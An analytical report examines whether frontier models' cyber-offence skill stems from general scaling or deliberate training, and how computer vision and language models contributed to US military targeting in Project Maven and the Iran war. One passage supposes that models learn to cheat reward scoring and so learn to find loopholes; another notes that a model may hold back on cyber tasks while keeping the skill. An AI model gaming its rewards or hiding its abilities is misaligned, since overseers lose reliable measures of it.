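An armed force faces far fewer obstacles when it uses the same skill on its own networks. It doesn't have to get past a hostile security team, and it can give the model source code, passwords and a copy of the system to break. These conditions are much closer to those in ExploitBench, where the model is given the vulnerable software at the start. AISI's engineers have already used frontier models to look for configuration mistakes in their own research platform.

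The gain depends on how quickly the force can fix the flaws the model finds. Haigh advises organisations to fix flaws within hours, which is feasible for an office network but much harder on a warship in combat.

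## Whether cyber skill came from general scaling or deliberate training

Anthropic attributes the jump in hacking skill that came with Claude Mythos Preview to general improvements in the model, while some outsiders suspect that the company trained the model on cyberattacks. The jump counts as general scaling if the skill transferred from those general improvements, and as targeted investment if it came from training on cyberattacks.

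### What Anthropic said

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to a small group of technology and security companies, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Anthropic says it did not explicitly train the model for its cyber skills, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", according to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*.

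Anthropic's statement that it did not explicitly train the model to hack is about the purpose of the training, so it could be true even if the model learned from security material. Pretraining data from the web almost certainly includes security advisories, hacking tutorials and published exploits, and the model's coding exercises may have included security bugs to repair.

*Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, retells the claim in a stronger form, saying that Anthropic did not train the model on security-related tasks at all. That would rule out the bug-repair exercises, but the wording in Digital Watch would not.

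Anthropic's statement deserves some weight because only the company knows what it trained the model on. But Anthropic presents itself as careful, so it also has a reason to prefer the explanation that a dangerous skill emerged without deliberate training.

### The case for practice on cyberattacks

Beren Millidge, a researcher who works on post-training, proposed the main alternative soon after the announcement. He hypothesizes that Mythos Preview was probably the first model to receive serious reinforcement learning on attacking and defending software, and that most of its improvement in cyber skill came from this training. He calls the idea "highly speculative" and says he has no inside information. He does not discuss Anthropic's denial.

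He begins by arguing that the training would be easy. Hacking suits this kind of practice, and the web offers an enormous variety of open-source software to attack. Anthropic had already built isolated test environments for training its models to program. It also regularly tested its models' hacking skills for safety reasons, so it had exercises it could turn into training material. These points make the training plausible, but they aren't evidence that it took place.

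Millidge also argues from the model's scores, where he sees huge gains in cyber skill, substantial gains in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas. He thinks larger pretraining runs produce broad, modest improvements, while a spike in one skill usually means that a developer worked on that skill.

Anthropic's results fit this pattern less well than Millidge suggests, because Mythos Preview also improved greatly outside cyber security. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the results, lists a score of 97.6% for the model on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, up from 42.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, the score rose from 80.8% to 93.9%, cutting failures by about two-thirds. A defender of Millidge's view could reply that a program can check mathematics and code too, and that Anthropic may have trained the model intensively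 in all three areas at once.

General improvement alone could also produce a sudden jump in hacking skill. Writing an exploit usually takes a chain of steps, each of which has to work. A model that gets each step right 70% of the time will complete a ten-step exploit in about 3% of its attempts, while a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete it in about 60%. Cheng and colleagues say that, in Anthropic's internal testing, Mythos Preview's ability to combine partial exploits into complete attacks worried them most. A model that became more reliable at programming would improve at this even with no practice at hacking.

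The newsletter writer uberdavid suggests another route in *From Code Completion to Zero-Day Hunter*. Models in training sometimes cheat, earning the reward through a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. Enough coding practice with imperfect scoring could therefore teach a model to look for loopholes in any system. If so, Anthropic would have trained its model's hacking skill by accident, and the skill would count as transfer. The idea is plausible, since cheating a scoring program and breaking into a server both involve finding something the designer overlooked. Testing it would require Anthropic's training records.

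General scaling is important even in Millidge's hypothesis. He thinks the model's existing programming skill gave it enough early successes to learn from. The view that scaling and targeted work depend on each other rests on this starting-rate mechanism.

### What a jump above the trend can show

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), it compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months).

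A jump like this suggests targeting because general progress has been fairly steady, so a sudden rise in one field calls for a cause specific to that field. But the index measures cyber skill against time, and the better comparison is with general ability. In a simple form:

cyber score = a + b × general score + e

Here a and b are constants fitted to many models, and e is the part of a model's cyber score that its general ability doesn't explain. If Mythos Preview was also seven months ahead on general tests, e could be close to zero. If it was on trend in everything else, e would be large, and deliberate cyber training would be the first explanation to check. Epoch AI did not make this comparison, but Anthropic reports a "striking leap" over Opus 4.6 on many of its benchmarks, so at least some of the seven-month lead probably reflects general ability.

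Even a large e would not prove that a developer deliberately trained a model for cyber skill. The developer might have trained it unusually hard on low-level programming for commercial reasons, which would also raise its score on the index. Progress may also have been speeding up across the industry, since GPT-5.5 was ahead of the trend too. Axios reported on the day of Anthropic's announcement that OpenAI was already finalising a model similar to Mythos. A small e would not rule out deliberate training either, because the trend may already reflect cyber training in earlier models, which would make a heavily targeted model look ordinary.

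In its index, Epoch distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview, taken from an internal checkpoint (a saved copy of a model partway through training), from the much stronger version that companies received in April. The early version was very close to GPT-5.5. Since pretraining comes first, the improvement between the two versions probably came from post-training. This weakens the idea that size alone produced the jump, but the improvement could have come from general practice at coding and long tasks as easily as from practice at hacking.

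Some individual scores look even more suggestive. CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attack operations, gives credit only for complete runs. Epoch lists these results:

| Model | Developer | Complete runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 36.7% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 16.6% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 0% |

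Irregular told Epoch that scores from different companies are comparable, so different versions of the test are unlikely to explain the gap. But the models are poorly matched. Google released Gemini 3 Pro about five months before Mythos Preview appeared, and AISI estimates that cyber skill doubles in less time than that. Meta released Muse Spark in the same month as Mythos Preview, but Epoch gives no measure showing that the two have equal general ability. All-or-nothing scoring also exaggerates the differences.

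According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic withheld cyber-focused training from Opus 4.8, yet the model completed about one run in six. A model can apparently score well above zero on this test through general skill, which is a better reason not to attribute the zeros to a lack of cyber training.

### Claude Opus 5 as a near-experiment

The best evidence comes from two Anthropic models, Mythos 5, released in June 2026, and Claude Opus 5, released in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which reports the model's test results, says the company did not deliberately train it on cybersecurity tasks. It describes Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 on many general tests and ahead on some. Comparing the two models' hacking skill is therefore close to a controlled test of whether general ability accounts for that skill.

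The baseline is Opus 4.8, the previous Opus model. Anthropic's account implies that neither Opus 4.8 nor Opus 5 was deliberately trained for cyber skill, so any improvement between them should have carried over from other training. The last column below gives the share of the gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 that Opus 5 closed.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
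| Finding flaws in open-source software | 61.5% | 79.4% | 80.0% | 97% |
| Full exploits on ExploitBench, of 410 runs | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
| Full exploits for Firefox flaws | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% | 55% |
| Nine CyScenarioBench challenges | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| Full hijacks of open-source software | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

The first and last rows come from one Anthropic test, in which a model is given about 830 places to examine in open-source projects but isn't told what is wrong there. A crash counts as finding a flaw, and taking control of the program earns the top score. In the Firefox test, the model must turn crashes found by an older Claude model into working exploits, with some of the browser's usual protections removed. The CyScenarioBench figures differ from Epoch's because they cover only a subset of that benchmark.

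The Opus 5 card gives 38.5% as Opus 4.8's rate of finding flaws, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 gives 61.5%. The two figures add up to 100%, so 38.5% is probably the share of places where the model found nothing.

These results are strong evidence that general improvement carries over to hacking, and they are hard to reconcile with the view that hacking skill comes only from practice at hacking. If Anthropic's account is accurate, general improvement alone raised the success rate on Firefox exploits almost sixfold and brought flaw-finding up to the level of the company's best hacking model.

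AISI's results support the same conclusion. AISI tested an early version of Opus 5 on its cyber ranges and judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Opus 5 finished The Last Ones in 8 of 10 attempts. On Doing Life, a similar range with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, although it completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. These ranges contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. Getting through them takes planning and persistence, which a model can learn from ordinary long programming tasks.

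Opus 5 still trails Mythos 5 at writing exploits, and deliberate training may be one reason. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the weakness as the intended result of not training Opus 5 directly on offensive cyber tasks. If so, Mythos 5 presumably had some of that training. But Mythos 5 scores only modestly above Mythos Preview, whose skills Anthropic said in April it did not explicitly train. Either something else explains most of the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, or the April statement covered less than it appeared to.

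The wording of the system cards offers a small hint. The chapter on cyber skills in the Opus 5 card opens with a denial of deliberate training. The same chapter opens without one in the Mythos 5 card and in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, released in September, though the omission may be unintentional.

Model size could also explain the gap. Anthropic sells Opus 5 as a cheaper alternative to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5, and cheaper models are often smaller. Writing exploits may require a larger model than finding flaws does. If so, the remaining gap would also come from general scaling.

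Other features of the comparison could make transfer look stronger than it was. Opus 5 was trained partly on text generated by other models. If any of that text came from a model skilled at hacking, Opus 5 could have received cyber training indirectly. Its training data also runs to May 2026, so it may include published accounts of some of the vulnerabilities used in the tests. Anthropic ran nearly all of these tests itself, apart from AISI's.

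Mythos 5.1 was better than Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws but not at finding them. It wrote a working Firefox exploit in 98.0% of trials and 222 full exploits in 410 ExploitBench runs, up from 132 for Mythos 5. It found flaws at a rate of 78.7%, no better than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. This pattern would fit Anthropic having added training in writing exploits, but the three models may also have scored almost the same on finding flaws because they reached the limit of what that test can measure.

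Mythos 5.1 showed a similar jump when METR tested it on AI research, doing markedly better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 at speeding up the training of a small language model. METR could not be sure of the cause, but thought it plausible that the models' training had been "specifically optimized" for similar tasks.

### Training a model to be worse at hacking

Anthropic says it also "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities while training Claude Opus 4.7, which came out about a week after the announcement of Mythos Preview. This means it tried to reduce those capabilities without making the model worse at everything else.

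The results can be followed on CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions.

| Model | Reported effort on cyber skill | CyberGym score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.6 | None reported | 74% |
| Opus 4.7 | Experiments to reduce it | 73.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Cyber-focused training withheld | 78.1% |
| Mythos Preview | "Not explicitly trained" | 83.1% |

jcmunera, a personal website, gives the figure for Opus 4.7 and calls its ten-point deficit against Mythos Preview intentional. That comparison is misleading, because Opus 4.7 was a weaker model in general and would probably have scored lower anyway. Opus 4.6 is a fairer comparison. Anthropic says Opus 4.7 was notably better than Opus 4.6 at advanced software engineering, yet its CyberGym score stayed almost the same. The effort may therefore have cancelled out the improvement that better programming would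 normally bring.

This evidence is weak for such a strong claim, because it comes from one benchmark and Anthropic has not published a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the experiments for comparison. A model that has learned to hold back on cyber tasks will also score lower, even if it still has the skill. Still, the pattern agrees with the evidence from Opus 5. Hacking skill seems to rise with programming skill unless a developer works to prevent it.

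Comparing a specialised cyber version of a model with its general counterpart does not necessarily show how much extra training adds, because the difference between them may have nothing to do with training. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 have identical parameters, but Fable 5 has filters that detect cyber requests and usually pass them to Opus 4.8. In ExploitBench, the filters flagged 407 of 410 runs. On the Firefox test, a customer would therefore see a success rate of around 9% from Fable 5, the general product, and 88% from Mythos 5, the restricted one.

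Epoch's index includes OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. If it scored higher than GPT-5.5, the general model, the difference would show the value of cyber training only if GPT-5.5 answered every request in the test. Any refusals would account for part of the difference. Refusals could also make a commercial model look poor at hacking when an army tests it.

### Flaws that smaller models and older tools find

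Some critics doubt that there was much of a jump in cyber skill to explain. They point out that smaller models and earlier tools could already find many of the flaws that made Mythos Preview famous. This is a good argument about finding flaws, but it doesn't extend to exploiting them.

According to Epoch, the security start-up AISLE claims that even some small open-weight models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic presented as Mythos Preview's discoveries. If such models can also find flaws among millions of lines of code, which is harder than recognising them, a military could run many cheap models in parallel instead of waiting for the next frontier model. AISLE's claim covers several flaws out of a much larger number, and the company sells security services.

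The maintainers of curl, a widely used library for transferring data, had a similar experience. Outsiders have checked curl's code unusually thoroughly, and its maintainers had reportedly used several AI scanners before they tried Mythos Preview. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw "no evidence" that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools.

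Epoch concludes from this that the earlier tools seem to have found everything Mythos Preview would have found. One library is too little evidence for that conclusion. Nobody knows how many flaws remain in curl, so a single discovery could mean either that the model is no better than its predecessors or that almost no flaws were left to find.

Other organisations reported much larger gains, but these are harder to attribute to the model itself. Anthropic gave its partners up to $100 million worth of free use of the model to secure their software. Across 21 notable organisations, newly recorded serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But the partners had also greatly increased their searching, and an older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported doing a year's worth of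 testing in under three weeks, but it credited frontier models in general, including OpenAI's.

To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more spending, researchers would have to give an old and a new model the same software, budget and instructions. The closest available comparison is Anthropic's flaw-finding test, where Mythos Preview scored 76.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 61.5%. That improvement is modest, and far smaller than the gap between the two models in writing exploits.

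If ordinary models could already find most flaws, neither a huge pretraining run nor secret cyber training is needed to explain Mythos Preview's record at finding them. The open question would then be whether scaling or deliberate training explains its ability to write exploits. The two skills also help each other, since a model that can write an exploit can check whether a suspected flaw is real. Epoch thinks this may be part of why Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms and judges the severity of flaws better.

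### What would settle the cause

Anthropic could answer most of the question without revealing how to build the model. It could publish the share of reinforcement learning devoted to security exercises, including those meant mainly to teach programming. It could also publish exploit scores for checkpoints from the end of pretraining, after general post-training, and before and after any security exercises. A steady rise in scores would favour transfer, while a sharp rise during the security exercises would favour Millidge's view.

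An experiment would be even more convincing. A developer could give two copies of one pretrained model the same general post-training, then train one on cyberattacks and the other on ordinary programming, using the same computing power for each. The testers would have to remove refusals from both copies and test them on software flaws discovered after the training data ended.

Suppose the copy that practised attacks then wrote working exploits in 85% of trials. If the other copy managed 80%, the practice would have added very little. If it managed 10%, deliberate training would be the main cause of the skill. If it managed about 50%, the gap would resemble the one between Opus 5 and Mythos 5, but model size could not explain it. Repeating the experiment with a smaller pretrained model would show whether the practice works only on a strong model.

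AISI could run a version of this on an open-weight model. The result would not reveal how Anthropic trained Mythos Preview, but it would matter more to a defence ministry because it would show what the ministry could produce itself. Millidge thinks existing open-weight models could probably reach a similar level of hacking skill with the right practice, and that this will likely happen within a year, by about April 2027. If someone succeeds with a model that was available when he wrote, a larger pretraining run was not necessary for that level of skill. A failure would be harder to interpret, since either the model or the exercises could be the cause.

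## What each kind of AI added to intelligence and targeting

In cyber operations, a single general model performs most of the tasks, so outsiders struggle to tell how much of its ability comes from general scaling and how much from deliberate training. The contributions are easier to separate in the US system for finding and striking targets, because the Department of Defense spent about seven years on image detectors and targeting software before it added a commercial language model, and the components still do different jobs.

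### From drone video to Maven Smart System

The department launched Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran the project until late 2021, wanted computer vision, software that picks out objects in images, to scan the video first. As Kraus recounts in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project, one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to train a demonstration model on unclassified drone footage. The model could do little more than mark one kind of object with a white dot, but it impressed the deputy secretary of defense, who approved the project.

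The first detectors reached Somalia by the end of 2017 and did badly. They processed each frame of video separately, so their labels flickered and distracted the analysts, as Manson told Hendrix in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026). The analysts soon stopped using the detectors, but tried them again after the project sent someone who understood the analysts' work. During a live raid, an algorithm detected a person in the bushes whom no human screener had seen. Even then, according to Kraus, more than half of the detections were wrong.

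Cukor had hoped Google would build a map showing officers everything the detectors found. Google's employees protested in 2018 and the company did not renew its contract, so he turned to Palantir, a data company. Palantir's prototype became Maven Smart System, which puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The Army's 18th Airborne Corps began testing it for targeting in 2020. In 2022 the corps used it to pass possible Russian targets to Ukraine, 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest.

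The platform had no frontier model at that point. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Claude then supplied the platform's language abilities, until a dispute between Anthropic and the department put Claude's future there in doubt.

### A targeting cycle, step by step

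In the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, a targeting officer in the corps described the cycle as it worked in 2023. A satellite takes a photograph or radar image. Detectors search the image for objects such as missile launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and mark them on a map that the whole staff can see. Analysts accept or reject each detection and check it against rules the commander has already approved. These rules cover which targets are most valuable, what standard a detection must meet and how to attack each type of target.

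Accepted detections go to Target Workbench, the part of the platform that ranks targets and sends them to the artillery's fire-control computers or, over a data link, to aircraft. In a January 2023 exercise, the staff used it to send targets to an artillery brigade in Nevada, which fired live rounds, and to a B-52 that dropped live bombs in North Carolina.

Later versions also use an algorithm to rank the aircraft and launchers that could attack a target, and a user can compare them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The language model works alongside this software. Stealth Edit Watch's *NPR Removes Mention of Bloomberg Journalist's Role* reproduces an NPR interview in which Manson says Claude can help with everything except the final approval.

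| Step | Detectors | Workflow software | Language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gather | No role | Puts the sensor feeds on one map | Analyses documents that users upload |
| Find | Mark objects in images | Shows the marks to the whole staff | Looks for patterns across thousands of detections |
| Check | Learn later from analysts' corrections | Records what analysts accept or reject | Answers questions about detections in plain English |
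| Choose a weapon | No role | Ranks the available weapons | Suggests courses of action |
| Approve | No role | Carries the request up the chain of command | Helps prepare the request, but a person decides |
| Strike | No role | Sends the target to the firing unit | No known role |
| Assess the damage | Can help if they recognise wreckage | Stores the assessments | No known role |

The last column is the least certain because some of it comes from Palantir's own documents and demonstrations, and a demonstration doesn't show how often officers use a tool in war. But Bateman and Manson are clear about the main division of labour, which is that the language models speed up decisions and do not find the targets in the images.

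### What the detectors needed

Computer vision matters because there are so many images to review. The chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day's imagery from its satellites. The armed forces collect far more imagery than Maxar does. Writing reports faster would have helped little, because analysts could never look at most of the images.

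A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a satellite photographs 100,000 vehicle-sized objects, of which 100 are missile launchers. A detector finds 90 of the launchers and mistakes one in every thousand other objects for a launcher, producing about 100 false alarms. More than half of its alarms are false, but an analyst has to check about 190 objects instead of 100,000. The ten missed launchers are a worse problem because nobody will look at them. Public accounts of Maven's accuracy rarely separate false alarms from missed targets, so their percentages are only a rough guide.

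Making detectors this useful took a lot of labour. The project had several years of old drone footage but could not use it. Manson told The Wire China that volunteers from the armed services labelled images inconsistently, and that some got so fed up they scrawled expletives on the images. The project then tried a series of companies, with mixed results. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which took over much of Maven's image work, now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of Manson's book, says a single algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, and that the project narrowed more than 1,500 algorithms to about two dozen for use in Ukraine.

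The detectors also transferred poorly to new places. Some that had become good enough in the desert fell to 30% accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. In Ukraine, scores initially fell to between 10% and 30%. The detectors could not tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret, so they were no use for assessing damage. Scores recovered after the vendors retrained them on satellite images of Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv.

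Since 2023, the department has made a similar effort to recognise Chinese warships. One detector worked well enough to show to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, but Manson says accuracy is still lower than anyone would want, despite an enormous amount of data.

This history strongly supports the case for targeted investment. The detectors improved when people collected and labelled the right images, which a better chatbot in 2022 would not have supplied. The history also shows that targeted spending may bring disappointing results for years. Frontier models can now interpret images and might eventually label the training data or replace some detectors, but they played no such part in Maven's early gains.

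### What the platform did without a language model

Maven's most impressive published result also came before Claude. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of the American targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff and which many people consider the most efficient in US history. The study is based on interviews between June 2023 and February 2024, and describes a system that combined sensor data, computer vision and workflow software.

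The corps did this in exercises, where nobody was trying to hide from it or shoot back. Probasco also withholds details of the system because the armed forces still use it, so outsiders can't check the comparison. But even if the true saving in staff was closer to tenfold than a hundredfold, the corps would still have made a very large gain without using a language model.

Probasco calls the platform more of an organisational feat than a technical one. At least 21 companies took part, and engineers worked beside soldiers in 90-day cycles that ended in an exercise. When soldiers noticed an algorithm did worse as the weather changed, the developers improved it. Operators also switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy drop.

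Much of the benefit came from ordinary software. Cukor has said that before these tools, analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and only 3% analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that work now done in one system used to require eight or nine, and people had to move detections between them by hand. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, passing on targeting data took 12 hours in 2020 and now takes under a minute. Most of these savings would remain even if people still found every target themselves.

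### Dividing up a fiftyfold gain

An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency gave Manson the only well-known estimate of what each kind of AI contributed. According to Manson, in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, the United States could hit fewer than 100 targets a day before computer vision helped raise the number to 1,000. The second half of the estimate is the rise from 1,000 to 5,000 targets a day that Steckler reports.

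If the starting point was 100, computer vision multiplied the number by ten and language models multiplied it by five, for a total gain of fifty times. Logarithms are a natural way to divide a gain like this because they turn multiplication into addition:

Computer vision: log 10 / log 50 = 59%

Language models: log 5 / log 50 = 41%

On this measure, purpose-built AI contributed somewhat more than general models, but the result depends heavily on the method. If we count extra targets instead, computer vision added 900 a day and language models added 4,000, or 82% of the total increase.

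Each technology's share of the improvement also depends on the order of adoption. Language models arrived when the system was already producing thousands of detections for them to sort. Suppose the department had added them first and, with no detections to sort, they had raised the daily number only from 100 to 150. Computer vision would then have raised it from 150 to 5,000, and the language models' logarithmic share would be about 10%, even though the finished system was the same.

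| How the gain is divided | Computer vision | Language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Logarithms, starting from 100 a day | 59% | 41% |
| Logarithms, starting from 50 a day | 65% | 35% |
| Extra targets a day | 18% | 82% |
| Logarithms, with language models added first (invented example) | 90% | 10% |

There is also no separate figure for workflow software. If Cukor's percentages were right and software had eliminated all data collection time, the same analysts could have done about 33 times as much analysis (1 / 0.03). His numbers are surely a rough impression, but going by them, software alone could account for much of the tenfold gain that the official credits to computer vision. How much of the gain came from each matters less for the choice between general scaling and targeted investment, because the department paid for both the detectors and the workflow software to do a military job.

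The language models' share is harder to classify. Claude is a general model, so its skill at reading and summarising came mainly from general scaling. However, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that fitting a model into classified systems takes a lot of work, and Palantir also had to build the tools that connect Claude to the platform's data. The fivefold gain required both a capable model and a platform that supplied detections for it to sort. The gain is therefore better evidence that scaling and targeted work depend on each other than that scaling alone was enough.

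The estimate is also a single before-and-after figure for language models in general, so it can't show whether the number of targets kept rising as models improved or rose once, as it would have with any competent model. The evidence for general scaling would be much stronger if each new version of Claude had raised the number of targets on an otherwise unchanged platform.

Language models may also have contributed in ways the estimate doesn't count. CSIS thinks the government or its contractors may be using Claude to write and test Maven's code, though neither has confirmed it. If they are, some of the improvement in workflow software is also due to general models.

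Finally, the estimate comes from one unnamed official at an agency that helps run the programme, and its meaning is uncertain. Manson writes of targets that the United States was "able to hit", while GZERO Media (2026) describes the same figures as the number of targets the system could process. Both describe capacity, which may be far higher than the number of targets that forces strike.

### Targets struck in the Iran war

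The 2026 war with Iran was the first large American campaign to use both kinds of AI. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, began its strikes on 28 February. It counted about 6,000 targets in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026), more than 11,000 in *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) and more than 13,000 in its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) of 6 April, the 38th day. Its total for the first two days was more than 1,250, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. Since about 1,000 of those came in the first 24 hours, the approximate daily rates were:

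| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Day 2 | 250 | 250 |
| Days 3 to 13 | 4,750 | 430 |
| Days 14 to 29 | 5,000 | 310 |
| Days 30 to 38 | 2,000 | 220 |

The average over the whole period was about 340 a day, roughly a third of the capacity the official gave for computer vision alone and 7% of the capacity with language models. This doesn't refute the estimate, because something other than targeting may have limited the number of strikes. The White House's *Peace Through Strength* (2026) counts over 10,200 air sorties in 38 days, or about 270 a day. At that rate, each sortie would have had to strike about 19 targets to reach 5,000 a day, leaving aside missiles launched from ships and the ground. The number of targets worth striking also shrinks as a campaign goes on.

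CSIS describes the first day as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven Smart System. That is hard to reconcile with the introduction to the NPR interview, which Stealth Edit Watch also reproduces. According to that introduction, the first day was nearly double the scale of the 2003 "shock and awe" campaign against Iraq. If so, American forces could hit more than 500 targets in a day long before Maven existed. The official's starting figure of under 100 may therefore mean something narrower, such as the number of new targets a staff can find and prepare in a day.

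A force can prepare many targets before a war, but General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that more than 4,000 of the 13,000 were dynamic targets, which emerged during the fighting, according to LatestLY. That is about 105 a day. Fast detection and paperwork should matter most for these targets, because a mobile launcher may drive away within minutes. They matter less for a headquarters or factory that has been in the same place for years.

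Manson told Hendrix that hitting 1,000 targets in 24 hours "doesn't have to be because of AI". She reports that Central Command credited AI with cutting some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. The war is good evidence that American forces relied on both kinds of AI, but we can't tell from the number of targets struck how much either kind added, because nobody knows how many they would have struck without it.

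### More targets and the result of the war

The White House presented the campaign as a victory. It said the strikes had destroyed more than 85% of Iran's defence industrial base and 150 warships, and that Iran had agreed to a ceasefire and to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Steckler sees no strategic success in the campaign and compares counting targets to counting sorties and bombs in the Vietnam War, a notoriously poor measure of progress.

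The government's figures mostly measure destruction, which is only part of a war's purpose. Videos on Central Command's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026) page show that it was striking Iran again in July, so the April ceasefire had not ended the conflict. This supports Steckler's side of the argument, though it doesn't mean that AI made the result worse. A targeting system can help a force hit the targets its commanders choose, but the commanders still have to judge whether those strikes will change the enemy's behaviour.

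Steckler adds that targeting may be easier to automate than the other parts of military operations that hold back larger changes. If he is right, even a fiftyfold gain in targeting could bring a much smaller gain in military power. A force that already has more targets than bombs gains little from finding more targets, whether it uses a detector or a frontier model.

### Errors and civilian harm

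Faster targeting leaves people less time to catch mistakes. Army leaders have set a goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, where a decision can mean choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision. Kraus quotes an officer who described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media reports Manson's warning that the ability to verify and cross-check is quietly eroding, even though commanders still make the final decision.

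CSIS is more optimistic and says the platform can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it gives no error rates to support this. The claim is plausible for some tasks, since an analyst who no longer has to copy coordinates between systems has fewer chances to mistype them and more time to study the target. It is less plausible if commanders use all the saved time to approve more strikes.

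Better detection could also save lives. During the American withdrawal from Kabul, a drone strike that did not involve Maven killed ten civilians, and a member of the Maven team later argued that AI on the drones' cameras would have saved them. Kraus accepts that AI might spot civilians whom people miss, but considers the overall effect unclear because efficient targeting may encourage more strikes. For example, if a force makes 1,000 strikes and 2% of them hit civilians by mistake, it makes 20 such mistakes. If AI halves the error rate but the force makes five times as many strikes, it makes 50.

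On the first day of the Iran war, an American Tomahawk missile struck a girls' school and killed more than 165 people, according to the March 2026 NPR interview. Outdated intelligence was the likely cause, and nobody had confirmed by then whether AI played any part. If old records were to blame, a more accurate detector might not have helped, and faster software could have passed the error along sooner. Preventing such a mistake depends more on integration than on either kind of AI, because someone has to keep the records current and check them again before a strike.

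### Israel's targeting systems

Israel's campaign in Gaza is a second case of AI speeding up targeting. The three systems that Khlaaf and colleagues criticise are all purpose-built. Gospel recommends buildings to strike, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants, and Where's Daddy alerts operators when a marked person goes home.

Bateman, who worked in the Pentagon when Project Maven was starting, thinks AI let Israel pursue targets at a speed and scale that its military probably could not process responsibly. If so, to produce more targets than its people can properly check, a force needs data about particular people and places, and software that turns the data into a list, but not a frontier model. A civilian developer is unlikely to have that data.

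Language models could still add to such a system by translating intercepted calls or summarising reports for the officers who review the list. That would speed up the work around the recommendations, much as Claude does in Maven. The list would become more accurate only if the officers used the extra time and information to reject bad recommendations.

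## Staff work, planning and advice to commanders

Staff officers spend much of their time reading, writing and summarising, so general language models should suit their work better than most other military jobs. It is less clear whether models that learned from civilian text can also plan an operation or advise a commander in a crisis. The answer determines whether armies get these abilities largely as a by-product of general scaling or only after someone pays for military data, training or software.

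### From 50,000 users to two million

In 2025, Emil Michael said that fewer than 50,000 of the US Department of Defense's 3 million personnel used AI in their jobs, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The department launched GenAI.mil that December, and more than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*. In September, Graham (2026) reported that *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Capable chatbots had been on sale for years before the launch, so this growth probably came more from the department making them available at work than from better models.

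User numbers are also a poor measure of military gain. The department counted "tens of millions" of prompts in the first five months. Even 99 million would be only about 76 per user, or three to four a week. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that early users praised the service for writing memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted that it could do much more. Officials have also used it for reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). Lauren Kahn, a CSET analyst and former department adviser, told DefenseScoop that "the Pentagon is a world of paper" and that AI could dramatically speed up such work. She is probably right, but faster paperwork doesn't necessarily improve planning.

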